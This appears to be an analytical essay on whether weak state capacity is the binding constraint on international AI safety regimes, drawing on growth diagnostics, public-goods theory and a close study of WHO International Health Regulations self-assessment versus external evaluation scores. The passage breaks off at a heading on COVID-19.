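# Weak State Capacity as the Binding Constraint on International AI Safety Regimes

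## What an international AI safety regime asks of national governments

An international AI safety regime would be a set of rules shared by states, and the bodies and procedures that apply them, for preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. States have long run such regimes for infectious disease and nuclear material. For AI they have so far produced declarations, expert panels and discussion forums, but no treaty that binds countries worldwide. Under a binding regime, national governments would do much of the daily work. They would have to know where companies train the largest models, collect reports when AI systems go wrong, and oversee the systems that hospitals, banks and ministries use. Many governments lack the staff, legal power and information to do this, and some writers hold that this shortage limits international AI safety more than disagreement between states does.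 If they are right, funding a regulator in Accra or Dhaka may improve safety more than another round of summit talks, but if they are wrong, that regulator may have nothing to work on.

### From treaty text to result

Suppose states agree that companies must report serious AI incidents to a national authority within three days, and that the authority must pass the reports to an international secretariat. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes harm, or acts outside its permitted limits. No such worldwide rule exists, but the example shows what one would require of national governments.

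A rule requiring companies to report serious AI incidents needs a national law. Treaties bind states, and in most countries a company can legally ignore one until parliament passes a statute that defines a serious incident, sets the reporting deadline and attaches a fine.

The statute must also name a national authority, the body legally responsible for carrying out the international duty. This can take years. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026) draw on their careers in the Bangladeshi civil service and on several other countries' records. Ghana launched an AI strategy in October 2023, and its cabinet approved it in February 2026, but in April 2026 the Responsible AI Office promised in the strategy still did not exist. Without a functioning authority, a country has no designated body to receive incident reports.

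Governments also need staff who can interpret incident reports. If a hospital reports that its triage software ranked a patient wrongly, someone has to establish whether the nurses misused it, the local installation failed, or the underlying model has a fault shared by every hospital running it. Only a shared fault matters much to other countries. Chowdhury and Das expect new regulators in Bangladesh to start with officials on loan from other ministries, most without a background in machine learning. Such officials can log the report but will struggle to identify which of the three problems occurred.

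Without the company's records, such as logs, the model version and the results of earlier tests, even good analysts must rely on the company's account of what happened. Developers in the United States and China hold most of these records. According to the London think tank Chatham House, regulators largely depend on voluntary access or what developers choose to report, and cannot compel wholesale disclosure of training data or safety test results.

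The authority then has to send its finding to the secretariat in a format that allows comparison and through a channel that protects trade secrets and security-sensitive details. A government may also decline to send it because the incident embarrasses a minister or a national company. The secretariat has to check the finding by comparing it with reports from other countries that use the same model and asking about the differences, which requires its own analysts and the right to ask questions. Without that check, it cannot tell whether a country that reports no incidents had none or has nobody looking for them.

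Losses compound along such a chain, so a country that is fairly competent at every step can still lose almost half of its incidents. If each of the six steps (law, authority, staff, data, report, check) succeeds nine times in ten, and failures are independent, only about 53 per cent of incidents end in a checked result (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

### Capacity and will

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out a task it has taken on. It consists of staff, legal authority, data, equipment and money. Will is the government's decision to use them.

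The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), describes cases in which governments lacked either the willingness or the capacity to cooperate, but not both. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out, Chinese authorities knew enough to report it but kept it secret. They broke no rule, because the international health regulations of the time required reports only of plague, cholera and yellow fever. Smallpox eradication had the opposite problem. By Barrett's analysis, countries had good reason to eliminate the disease once others were doing so, and coordination alone should have been enough, but some poor countries lacked the means.

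Lack of capacity and lack of will are hard to separate in practice, because capacity depends on budgets and governments choose their budgets. A government that underfunds its regulator for ten years and then blames a lack of staff has a problem of will that looks like a problem of capacity. One test is to hold the budget fixed and ask whether the government would carry out the rule if it were given the missing people, powers or records. If it would, capacity was the obstacle. The test is hard to apply because governments rarely admit that they would rather not comply.

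### What makes a constraint binding

The phrase "binding constraint" has a more exact meaning than "serious problem". Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, developed it for poor countries whose governments faced long lists of recommended economic reforms and could manage only a few. They treat an economy as a set of distortions, τ₁ to τₖ, each of which opens a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who do it. The effect on welfare, u, of a small change in distortion j is

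du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ · ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

where μᵢˢ and μᵢᵖ are the social and private values of activity i. The number λⱼ measures the direct gain from easing distortion j. The sum collects the side effects on every other distorted activity, which Hausmann and colleagues consider nearly impossible to work out in advance. Their advice is therefore to look for the largest λ and start there. In plain words, a binding constraint is the limit whose loosening, with everything else unchanged, would improve the result most.

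The largest distortion need not be the binding one. If firms see no projects worth borrowing for, abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth. Hausmann and colleagues make the same point with schooling in Brazil and El Salvador, where workers had few years of it. In Brazil, educated workers earned a large premium, which suggests that employers were short of them. In El Salvador, the premium was below the regional average, so more graduates would mostly have meant lower pay for graduates. El Salvador's saving was also low, but this was not what held investment back. When emigrants sent large sums home, domestic saving fell by almost as much, and total investment did not change.

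An incident analyst's time has no market price to show whether it is scarce, but a queue can show this. If files are waiting for analysts, staff are scarce, and if analysts are waiting for files, something else is. Suppose an authority has four analysts who can each assess ten incident files a month, and companies volunteer fifteen files a month. The number assessed is the smaller of the files received and ten times the number of analysts, which in this case is fifteen.

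| Analysts | Files received per month | Files assessed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 |
| 8 | 100 | 80 |

Doubling the staff changes nothing while companies hand over only fifteen files. A law that obliges them to hand over a hundred raises the result from 15 to 40 with no new hires, and each new analyst then adds ten files, up to the tenth analyst. This arithmetic is too strict, since a clever analyst can learn something from press reports or users, but it shows how the constraint moves once a government has eased it. Hausmann and colleagues describe a similar shift in the Dominican Republic, which got around its main obstacle with modest reforms, grew fast for more than a decade, and then ran into a banking crisis as its weak institutions became the binding constraint.

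"Weak state capacity" is too coarse a diagnosis unless it specifies which part of capacity is weak, in which country, and for which task. The legal power to demand files is itself part of state capacity, so in the table one part of capacity (legal authority) is a binding constraint while another (staff) is not. If a foreign company holds the files and no domestic statute can reach it, the government could not solve the problem by becoming more capable.

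### Whose capacity counts

How much a severe constraint in one country matters to the world depends on how national efforts combine. Barrett's chapter distinguishes three ways they can.

For some goals, the weakest participant determines the result. Smallpox was not eradicated until every country had eliminated it, and antibiotic resistance can arise in any country and spread from there. Other goals, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, depend on the sum of efforts, because a tonne avoided counts the same in any country. For still others, the best single effort is enough. American researchers developed the polio vaccines with money from a private American charity, and the whole world uses them.

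How much it helps to aid the weakest country depends on the type of goal. Suppose five countries put in efforts of 9, 8, 3, 2 and 1. A weakest-link goal yields the lowest effort, 1; a summation goal yields the total, 23; and a best-shot goal yields the highest, 9. If aid doubles the weakest country's effort to 2, the weakest-link result doubles, the sum rises by about 4 per cent, and the best shot doesn't change. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link goal, and Barrett cites estimates of about $100 million in international assistance against benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Anomaly (2009), in a *Book Review* of Barrett's later *Why Cooperate?*, infers that weakest-link goals give each country a reason to support the stability of all the others. He notes that climate policy, by contrast, can do without Monaco and Montenegro.

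AI safety includes all three kinds of good. Research on how to make models safe is close to a best-shot good, as AI Impacts (2016) argued in an early application of Barrett's scheme, because everyone can use a method once one laboratory publishes it. Incident reports are mostly cumulative, so losing a small country's reports matters little unless an important incident happened there. Oversight of computing power looks like a weakest-link task, since a developer who wants to avoid scrutiny needs only one country without oversight. But that country must have the chips and the electricity, so most of the world's governments have little bearing on this task. Far more of them matter for preventing misuse of open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Barrett counts defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good because a pathogen released in any country threatens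 the rest, and an attacker who gets help from a downloaded model could likewise work from anywhere.

The concentration of frontier AI development in a few countries suggests that some governments' capacity matters more than others'. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point to the stark disparity between countries that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and countries that mainly use what others have built. They argue that this disparity leaves cooperation on safety measures to a few key decision-makers, and that talk of collective responsibility must not make those few less accountable.

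*Why Cooperate?* adds two more categories. One, coordination on common standards, is mostly self-enforcing. The other, mutual restraint, covers goods that countries supply by not doing something, such as not using nuclear weapons. A pause in training dangerous models would belong here. Refraining takes little administrative capacity, though checking that others refrain may take a great deal.

### What exists in late 2026

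A UN General Assembly resolution adopted in August 2025 created two of the main global bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the Assembly appointed in February 2026, produces an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all member states together to discuss the subject. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, neither body regulates or enforces anything. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

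The European Union's AI Act is binding law in 27 member states, and a central AI Office shares enforcement with market surveillance authorities in each country. This makes it the closest thing to a working model of an international regime, though its members are neighbours that share a court. Government testing bodies also have a network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and Kenya is the only African one. The network completed its first guidance on how to evaluate models in 2026.

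The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November 2026, affirms that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General called on countries to put safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

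### The case for capacity as the binding constraint

The case is strongest as a thought experiment in which every government is willing to act. Even if Washington and Beijing settled their differences tomorrow and every UN member ratified a well-drafted treaty, ratification alone would not give governments analysts or access to company records. The rules would take effect only in countries where all six steps already work, and because misuse crosses borders, the gaps elsewhere would expose everyone. Further agreement would then add little compared with greater state capacity.

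Several writers identify weak state capacity as a constraint on AI governance. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, states that many countries lack the skills, institutions, infrastructure and financing for robust AI governance, even where the political will exists. Chowdhury and Das cite an index of 40 countries in which middle-income states trail high-income states by more than 40 percentage points in their ability to implement AI regulation, and they insist that the gap "is not a matter of political will". The UN co-chairs' summary of the Geneva Dialogue lists as a point of emerging convergence that gaps in computing power, skills and institutional capacity shape which countries can govern AI at all. Heather Baser, writing in the same 2006 volume as Barrett, found that most developing countries could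 neither take a full part in negotiations over global public goods nor implement the results.

The main rival view, represented by Chatham House, is that competition between the United States and China blocks binding agreement before implementation becomes an issue. But Chatham House also accepts much of the capacity argument. It says that even governments that wanted to constrain AI companies would lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to test models independently.

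Chowdhury and Das document a shortage of state capacity, but a shortage need not be the binding constraint, as El Salvador's saving rate showed. They draw mainly on Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia, none of which is home to a developer of frontier models, and on national AI policies that cover health care, farming and many other subjects besides safety. Some of their evidence would fit a lack of will just as well. Ghana's cabinet took more than two years to approve a strategy that the government had already launched. Only eight of the EU's 27 members had formally designated their enforcement bodies by an August 2025 deadline, though naming an office costs a rich state very little. Rwanda supports their case better, because by 2023 it had raised US$1.2 million towards a five-year policy estimated to cost US$76.5 million.

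Supporters of the claim need a different kind of evidence, from countries that had the same international duties, wanted to meet them, and did better after gaining staff, powers or data. AI rules are too new to provide it, but the rules on reporting disease outbreaks are old enough, and under them governments score their own capacities every year.

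## Self-assessment and external evaluation under the International Health Regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) administers the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 196 countries. In 2005, after the SARS outbreak, WHO's member states adopted a new text that replaced the old list of three reportable diseases with a duty to report any health event that might spread across borders, whatever its cause. It entered into force in 2007. States also promised to build core capacities, meaning the staff, laboratories and procedures they need to detect, assess, report and respond to health threats.

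WHO has collected yearly scores for these capacities since 2010, but most of them are governments' assessments of themselves. Any conclusion about capacity therefore depends on how closely these self-assessments match external evaluations.

### The duty and the missed deadline

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current wording of the duty, including the changes states adopted in 2024. Local health workers must notice when disease or death exceeds the normal level for the time and place and report it at once. District or provincial officials must confirm the report and judge how urgent it is. The national government must be able, around the clock, to assess urgent reports, choose control measures, send specialists, arrange laboratory tests and run an emergency plan.

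States had five years from the regulations' entry into force, until 2012, to build the required capacities. A state that could show a justified need and a plan could take two more years. In exceptional circumstances, WHO's Director-General could grant another two on the advice of a committee of experts, so the last possible deadline for the original parties was 2016.

Many states missed the deadline. By 2015 a WHO review committee was reporting to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states, on requests for second extensions. Some states still fell short when the last extensions ran out. *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, by three WHO officials (Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour, 2019), gives the average score from outside evaluators as 56 per cent in 2017 and 52.6 per cent in 2018. The regulations attach no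 penalty to a missed deadline, and the committee of states that the 2024 amendments created to help with implementation must work in a "non-punitive" way.

Governments agreed to the rules and then failed to carry them out, as the argument from weak capacity would predict, but there are also signs of neglect. Only 60 countries returned the self-assessment questionnaire in 2014 (Tsai and Turbat, *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, 2020), although filling in a form takes far less capacity than building a laboratory. Nine years later, 194 of 196 states returned it (WHO, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024). Poor countries' capacity had not tripled in that time, but the Ebola and COVID-19 epidemics had drawn the attention of their governments and WHO.

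### The notification clock

Each state must designate a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that sends the state's urgent reports. Under the 2024 amendments, a state must also name a national authority to coordinate how the Regulations are carried out within the country, though one body may fill both roles. The amended text has applied since September 2025 to 182 of the 196 countries bound by the Regulations, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

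Suppose a district hospital's report of a cluster of unexplained deaths reaches the health ministry at nine on Monday morning. The ministry has 48 hours, until nine on Wednesday, to assess the event using a standard decision chart. If the assessment shows that the event may be an international emergency, the focal point must notify WHO within the next 24 hours. The notification is therefore due by nine on Thursday, 72 hours after the report arrived.

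Countries with weak systems lose the most time before a report reaches the national level, and neither time limit covers that stage. The 48-hour limit applies only to reports that have reached national officials, and the 24-hour limit starts only when those officials finish their assessment. If hospital staff do not notice the cluster, the country misses no notification deadline, however long the disease spreads.

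WHO has a partial remedy, because it also gathers information from sources other than governments and can find events that a national authority missed or concealed. When it picks up a rumour, it asks the state to verify it, and the state has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. If the state then declines WHO's offer to help, WHO can share its information with other countries. The 2024 amendments changed this from something WHO "may" do to something it "should" do when the risk is large enough.

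States often answer late. WHO sent 255 such requests in 2025 and received an answer to 61 per cent of them within 24 hours, according to WHO figures cited in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published for the advocacy group Third World Network. Ramakrishnan complains that WHO did not explain the delays or what happened to the other hundred or so requests.

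A first acknowledgement takes one e-mail, so a shortage of laboratories cannot explain a late one. The office may have nobody on duty at the weekend, or the official on duty may be waiting for a minister's permission. The five levels on which a government scores its focal point show how many ways there are to fail:

| Level | State of the focal point |
|---|---|
| 1 | One person who knows the job but lacks authority, resources and round-the-clock cover |
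| 2 | An office with a duty officer at all hours, but with too little legal standing to deal with the rest of government |
| 3 | An office with a clear mandate and enough resources, but unable to gather data or obtain clearance from other ministries |
| 4 | An office with the authority to reach the information and the decision-makers it needs |
| 5 | The same, fully equipped, with regular exercises and reviews |

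Funding can raise a focal point from level 1 to level 2, since a duty roster needs little besides salaries. Moving from level 3 to level 4 requires the ministries of agriculture, trade or defence to give up some control over their information, and donor funding cannot secure that. An AI authority that has to obtain incident records from a ministry of health or a central bank would face the same obstacle.

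### How a government scores itself

The table comes from the second edition of WHO's *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool* (SPAR, 2021), which covers 15 capacities through 35 indicators. The capacities include laws, financing, laboratories, surveillance, staff, border posts, food safety and radiation emergencies. For each indicator, the government picks one of five levels, and it may claim a level only if it meets every condition for that level and the levels below it.

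WHO turns each indicator's level into a percentage by dividing it by five, so level 3 becomes 60 per cent. The score for a capacity is the average of its indicators' percentages, so a country at levels 3 and 4 on a capacity's two indicators scores 70 per cent.

Because the lowest level is worth 20 points, the scale in practice runs from 20 to 100, and only a blank scores zero. A government that has never listed its laws on health emergencies still gets 20 per cent for its legal framework. The averaging also gives some indicators far more weight than others. Laboratories have five indicators and radiation emergencies have one. If a country's total is the plain average of its capacities, as it was in the first edition, the radiation indicator counts for 6.7 per cent of the total and each laboratory indicator for 1.3 per cent. Improving radiation by one level would then raise the total more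 than improving four of the five laboratory indicators by one level each.

The focal point or other designated officials fill in the form online. They state whether one official compiled it or several sectors took part, and whether they consulted by e-mail or in a meeting. WHO's system flags possible errors and WHO staff review the submissions, but nobody visits to check them. WHO publishes the results and uses them to track progress towards one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. WHO warns in its description of the indicator, *International Health Regulations (2005) SPAR second edition (IHR SPAR 2021- )*, that states interpret the tool differently and that users should be careful when comparing scores from different editions.

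That caution matters because the form has changed twice. From 2010 to 2017, states answered a 256-question questionnaire. In 2018, WHO replaced it with the first edition of SPAR, which had 24 indicators in 13 capacities and introduced the five levels. WHO replaced that edition with the present one in 2021.

### How outside experts score it

The review panels that followed the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 judged the self-assessments flawed because they did not necessarily show what countries could do. In response, WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) in February 2016. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. A government asks for an evaluation and first scores itself. A team of experts led by WHO then spends a week in the country, reviews the evidence with local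 officials, and settles the strengths, weaknesses and scores in what the paper calls a collaborative process. The second edition of the JEE had 49 indicators in 19 areas, also on a scale of 1 to 5. WHO publishes the report with its scores and recommendations, and the government is supposed to base a national action plan on it.

The external score reflects both the country's self-assessment and the visiting evaluators' judgment, because the evaluators start from the country's draft and can correct only what they notice in a week.

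The procedure is also voluntary, and WHO recommends repeating it every four or five years. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) lists the willingness of the country's leaders, dedicated funding and an external team among the conditions for holding one, but does not identify a standard source of funding. WHO's regional offices support many of the evaluations, and in 2023 they helped 19 African countries hold 20 of them. Razavi and colleagues observe that rich countries have made little use of the procedure. The external evaluation therefore covers mostly poorer states, once or twice a decade, while the self-assessment covers almost every state every year.

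### What the comparisons found

*Measuring Global Health Security* (Tsai and Katz, 2018) made an early comparison of the 32 countries that had a published external evaluation and a self-assessment from the same year. External scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower than self-assessed scores on the five-point scale, equivalent to 20 to 30 points out of 100.

Kandel and colleagues found a similar gap in 2017, when self-scores averaged 75 per cent and external scores 56. A year later, with the new form in use, the averages were 53.2 and 52.6, and the correlation between the scores had risen from 0.59 to 0.87. They attributed the closer agreement to clearer questions, the replacement of 256 questions by one choice of level per indicator, and countries' experience of hosting evaluators. The gap narrowed because the average self-score fell by about 22 points, while the average external score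 fell by only about 3. However, most of the countries evaluated in 2018 were not those evaluated in 2017, which may explain part of the fall.

Stone, Weg and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of Alignment Between WHO Joint External Evaluation and State Party Self-Assessment*, reached the opposite conclusion using data for 2018 and 2019. They wanted to know whether the US Department of Defense could use the scores to plan its health work with partner countries. They converted the self-assessment percentages to the external evaluation's five levels in three ways, one of which lowered the self-assessment scores, and the two sets of scores disagreed each time. They noted that many capacities were defined differently in the two tools.

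Razavi and colleagues compared the wording of the 24 self-assessment indicators with that of the external evaluation. They found counterparts for 23, of which 13 matched directly. They describe a high "correlation" between the tools, but this refers to the overlap in subjects, since they compared no scores. The external evaluation was more detailed for the other ten counterparts. For example, it had five indicators for communicating risks to the public, where the self-assessment had one. A government could honestly give itself a higher mark simply because the self-assessment was less demanding.

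Tsai and Turbat asked whether dishonesty played a part. They supposed that governments facing a free press and active citizens would find it harder to inflate their scores, so countries with strong civil liberties should have smaller gaps. They used ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political freedom, for 74 countries with external evaluations, and divided the countries into those with gaps above and below the average. Countries with strong civil liberties were instead more common in the group with large gaps. In a regression that also included the Human Development Index, a UN measure of income, health and education, civil liberties had no clear effect in either direction (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.30 to 1.57). More developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap (3.18, interval 1.71 to 5.93). Tsai and Turbat concluded that developed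 countries interpret the criteria differently. They also wrote that countries with few civil liberties tended to overrate themselves, which their regression does not establish.

Human resources was the only one of 13 items for which self-assessed and external scores did not differ significantly in either year studied. The study notes that every country has health professionals and some training in field epidemiology, and staff are easy to count. Governments overrated themselves more on laws, coordination and emergency response, partly because an evaluator has to judge whether these arrangements work.

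### The largest comparison

Bishowkarma and colleagues, who all work for WHO, collected every case between 2016 and 2023 in which a state completed both assessments in the same calendar year and WHO held the scores. They found 108 evaluations in 93 states. Experts at WHO headquarters matched the indicators that measured the same thing, 29 in all but between 9 and 28 in any one period, which produced 1,445 pairs of scores. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the external score from the self-score, both on the 100-point scale, and estimated the averages with a model that allows for repeated observations of the same state.

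Self-scores were on average 13.2 points higher than the evaluators' scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10.3 to 16.0. One level is worth 20 points, so the average gap is about two thirds of a level. Because indicators are scored in whole levels, this gap would result if governments placed themselves one level higher than the evaluators did on two indicators out of three and agreed with them on the third.

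The gap shrank as WHO revised the tools:

| Period | Self-assessment form | Evaluations | Matched indicators | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | Questionnaire | 52 | 11 | 20 |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | SPAR, first edition | 31 | 9 | 8 |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | SPAR, second edition | 3 | 10 | slightly above 8 |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | SPAR, second edition | 22 | 28 | 6 |

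The overall figure of 13.2 points is mostly an average across these periods, so it describes neither the old questionnaire nor the present form. Weighting the three larger periods by their number of evaluations gives (52 × 20 + 31 × 8 + 22 × 6) / 105, or about 13.5 points.

Dates also explain much of the difference between regions, which could be mistaken for a difference in candour. The gap was 22.9 points in South-East Asia and 8.0 in Europe, but seven of the ten South-East Asian evaluations date from the first period, compared with five of the fifteen European ones. If every region had a gap of 20 points in the first period and 7 afterwards, the gap would be about 16 points in South-East Asia and about 11 in Europe. Both figures lie within the confidence intervals that Bishowkarma and colleagues report. Their larger study does not support Tsai and Turbat's finding that more developed countries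 overrate themselves more, since the gap was 11.5 points in low-income countries and 11.0 in high-income ones.

### Whether self-reports have become reliable

Bishowkarma and colleagues stress that in the latest period 25 of the 28 matched indicators showed no significant difference between the self-assessment and external evaluation scores. This result is not enough to show that governments now report their capacities accurately.

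The drop from 20 points to 8 came when WHO replaced the questionnaire. The old form did not use the five levels, and Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that its scores are less comparable by design. The new form could therefore have reduced the disagreement without officials becoming more candid. The study also followed nine indicators through all the editions. Seven differed significantly in the first period and only one in the last, which looks more like a real improvement. But the researchers matched these indicators by concept and did not compare the detailed conditions for each level, which WHO had rewritten in the meantime.

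Tsai and Turbat provide better evidence for a change in behaviour. Between 2016 and 2017, self-scores fell significantly on all 13 items, although the questionnaire stayed the same. The average score for legislation, for example, fell from 81.5 to 73.5, and that for chemical emergencies from 60.5 to 55.3. These averages cover more countries in 2017 than in 2016, but Tsai and Turbat also used a paired test, which compares each country with itself. External evaluations had begun in 2016, and governments may have lowered their scores because they had learned what the evaluators expected or knew that evaluators would visit. Tsai and Turbat also mention the possibility that money for preparedness was running short and capacities had really declined.

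The latest figure rests on 22 evaluations, too few to reliably detect a moderate gap. If the difference on a given indicator varies between countries with a standard deviation of 20 points, or one level, the average across 22 countries has a standard error of 20/√22, about 4.3 points. The average gap is then statistically significant only if it is about 9 points or more, and a true gap of 6 points would be detected less than one time in three. With the 52 evaluations of the first period, an observed average gap of 6 points would have been significant.

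If the 25 indicators had no gap, the other three would each need a gap of 6 × 28 / 3 = 56 points to produce the 6-point average. That is nearly three levels, when the largest possible gap is four. It is much more likely that many of the 25 have a modest gap that the tests missed. Six points is three tenths of a level, so a typical government would be rating itself one level too high on eight or nine of the 28 indicators. The number of disagreements may be higher still, because errors in the other direction cancel out in the average.

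A clear gap remains between self-assessed and external scores for infection control, the tracking of infections that patients catch in hospital, and the functions of the national focal point. Governments still overrate the focal point, the office through which every international report passes, after more than a decade of scoring it under the same definition.

The countries in the sample also volunteered for evaluation. A government that expects an embarrassing result can decline to invite evaluators, and nobody knows how its self-score would compare with an external one. The sample is also missing some volunteers. WHO's report on 2023 mentions 26 evaluations in Africa, the Eastern Mediterranean and the Western Pacific, and Sri Lanka held one that September, yet the study has only 22 for the eighteen months to December 2023. Some scores may not have reached WHO's online portals when the researchers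 collected the data.

Taking both scores from the same calendar year creates a further difficulty. WHO collects self-assessments from the second half of the year until the end of the following February, so a country evaluated in March could consult the evaluators' scores when it filled in its own form that autumn. The study cannot distinguish a government that judged itself accurately from one that copied those scores. A stricter test would compare the external score with the previous year's self-score, from before the evaluators came.

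There is hardly any evidence for some countries. The Americas contributed only two evaluations, and the confidence interval for the region's gap runs from −6.8 to 33.5 points. Countries there tend to use the self-assessment form as the basis for voluntary external reviews, which may be why so few hold a JEE. Of the 19 evaluations in high-income countries, only six date from after early 2018. Among regions with enough data, agreement worsened in the latest editions only in Europe. If an AI regime adopted the same kind of scoring, its designers would learn least from this record about the rich states where most of the leading developers are based.

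WHO employs the researchers, designed both tools, runs the self-assessment and leads the external evaluations. WHO staff also decided which indicators counted as matching, and the results depend on that choice. Kandel, the lead author of the 2019 comparison, also co-authored this one. The researchers disclose their employment and report the gap and most of the weaknesses of their data. Still, both studies that found the scores converging were by WHO staff, while Stone and colleagues, who looked at the scores for an outside user, found that they did not match. An independent team could settle the matter by repeating the matching without seeing the scores.

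Even if self-assessment and external scores agreed perfectly, both could be wrong. No objective measure of health security exists, as Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge, and external scores vary with the expertise of the visiting team. Agreement would also not show that countries with higher scores cope better with real outbreaks.

### Why agreement is best at low scores

Self-scores and external scores agreed best when both were below 40 or above 80, and worst in between. Bishowkarma and colleagues infer that the self-assessment can be trusted to identify the countries in greatest need. They also mention that a bounded scale leaves less room for disagreement at its ends. This explains more of the pattern than they acknowledge.

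They used a Bland–Altman plot, a chart that sets the difference between two measurements against their average. Scores on the current tools lie between 20 and 100. If the average of a pair is *m*, the largest difference the two scores can have is

2 × min(*m* − 20, 100 − *m*)

At an average of 30, one score must be 20 and the other 40. At an average of 60, one could be 20 and the other 100. Imagine two evaluators who draw their levels by lot, each of the five being equally likely. They would know nothing about the country, yet their scores would show the same pattern:

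| Average of the two scores | Largest possible gap | Average gap if both draw lots |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 27 |
| 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 | 48 |
| 70 | 60 | 40 |
| 80 | 40 | 27 |
| 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The same limit applies to averages over many indicators, because they also lie between 20 and 100. Only the first period differs somewhat, since the old questionnaire allowed scores down to zero. Close agreement at the low end therefore does not prove that the self-scores there are accurate. That would require a statistic comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, and the researchers report none.

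The limits of the scale do not fully explain why the scores differ most in the middle. Two evaluators scoring at random would also disagree most there, but each would give the higher score half the time. In the real data, governments usually give the higher score, so the middle of the scale also contains a bias. One likely cause is the wording of the levels. The lowest levels describe conditions that are close to matters of fact, such as whether a country has reviewed its laws or whether anyone answers the telephone at night. At higher levels, officials must judge whether an office is "sufficiently organized" or its budget adequate. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that governments tend to count a capacity once it exists, while external evaluators ask whether it works.

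Low self-scores still deserve more trust than high ones, because the known error in self-scoring is overstatement. A government that puts itself at level 1 or 2 has little room to exaggerate, and its true level is unlikely to be much higher unless it is understating its abilities in order to attract aid. A government that puts itself at level 4 may well be at level 3, which on the focal point scale means that its office cannot obtain what it needs from other ministries.

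## Whether health capacity scores predict performance in outbreaks

If weak capacity limits what an international regime can achieve, countries with higher capacity scores should control disease better. Before 2020, researchers found signs that they did. COVID-19 was a much harder test, with outcomes for nearly every country, and many early studies of the pandemic found no benefit from a high score.

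### Evidence from before the pandemic

*Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* (Satria, Tsai and Turbat, 2022) found that a 10 per cent rise in capacity scores was associated with 14 to 20 per cent fewer cross-border infectious disease events between 2010 and 2016. The paper describes the effect as global, although its title refers only to Europe. Poor record-keeping is unlikely to explain the result, because countries with weak surveillance miss more outbreaks and should therefore record fewer. Wealth could more plausibly explain it, because countries that can pay for laboratories can also pay for clean water and vaccines.

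*Are countries' self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable?* (Tsai and Tipayamongkholgul, 2020) averaged self-assessed scores on eight core capacities for 100 countries in 2016 and 160 in 2017. Countries with low averages had a significantly higher risk of poor results against infectious disease.

In *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested whether evaluation scores predict deaths from ordinary infections and from COVID-19. They compared the 91 countries with a published evaluation and usable death figures, adjusting for age, access to health care and several other factors. For 2019, each extra percentage point on the evaluation was associated with a decrease of 0.03 in the logarithm of communicable disease deaths per 100,000 people. If these are natural logarithms, a country scoring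 ten points higher had about 26 per cent fewer deaths per 100,000 people (e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74), with a confidence interval from roughly 10 to 33 per cent.

For COVID-19, the relationship was at first reversed. Three months into the pandemic, ten extra points on the evaluation were associated with about 65 per cent more recorded deaths (e^0.5 ≈ 1.65). At six and twelve months, Jain and colleagues found no significant association. They conclude that the evaluation may suit small outbreaks of known diseases better than pandemics of new ones.

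Their 2019 figures, however, are weak evidence about outbreaks of any size. Most communicable disease deaths come from infections that are always present, such as tuberculosis, malaria and pneumonia. A low death rate from these suggests a working health service, but a country with a low rate can still be slow to notice cholera. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, found a similar split in 96 countries, where higher scores were associated with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia but more reported COVID-19 infections.

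### What COVID-19 did to the scores

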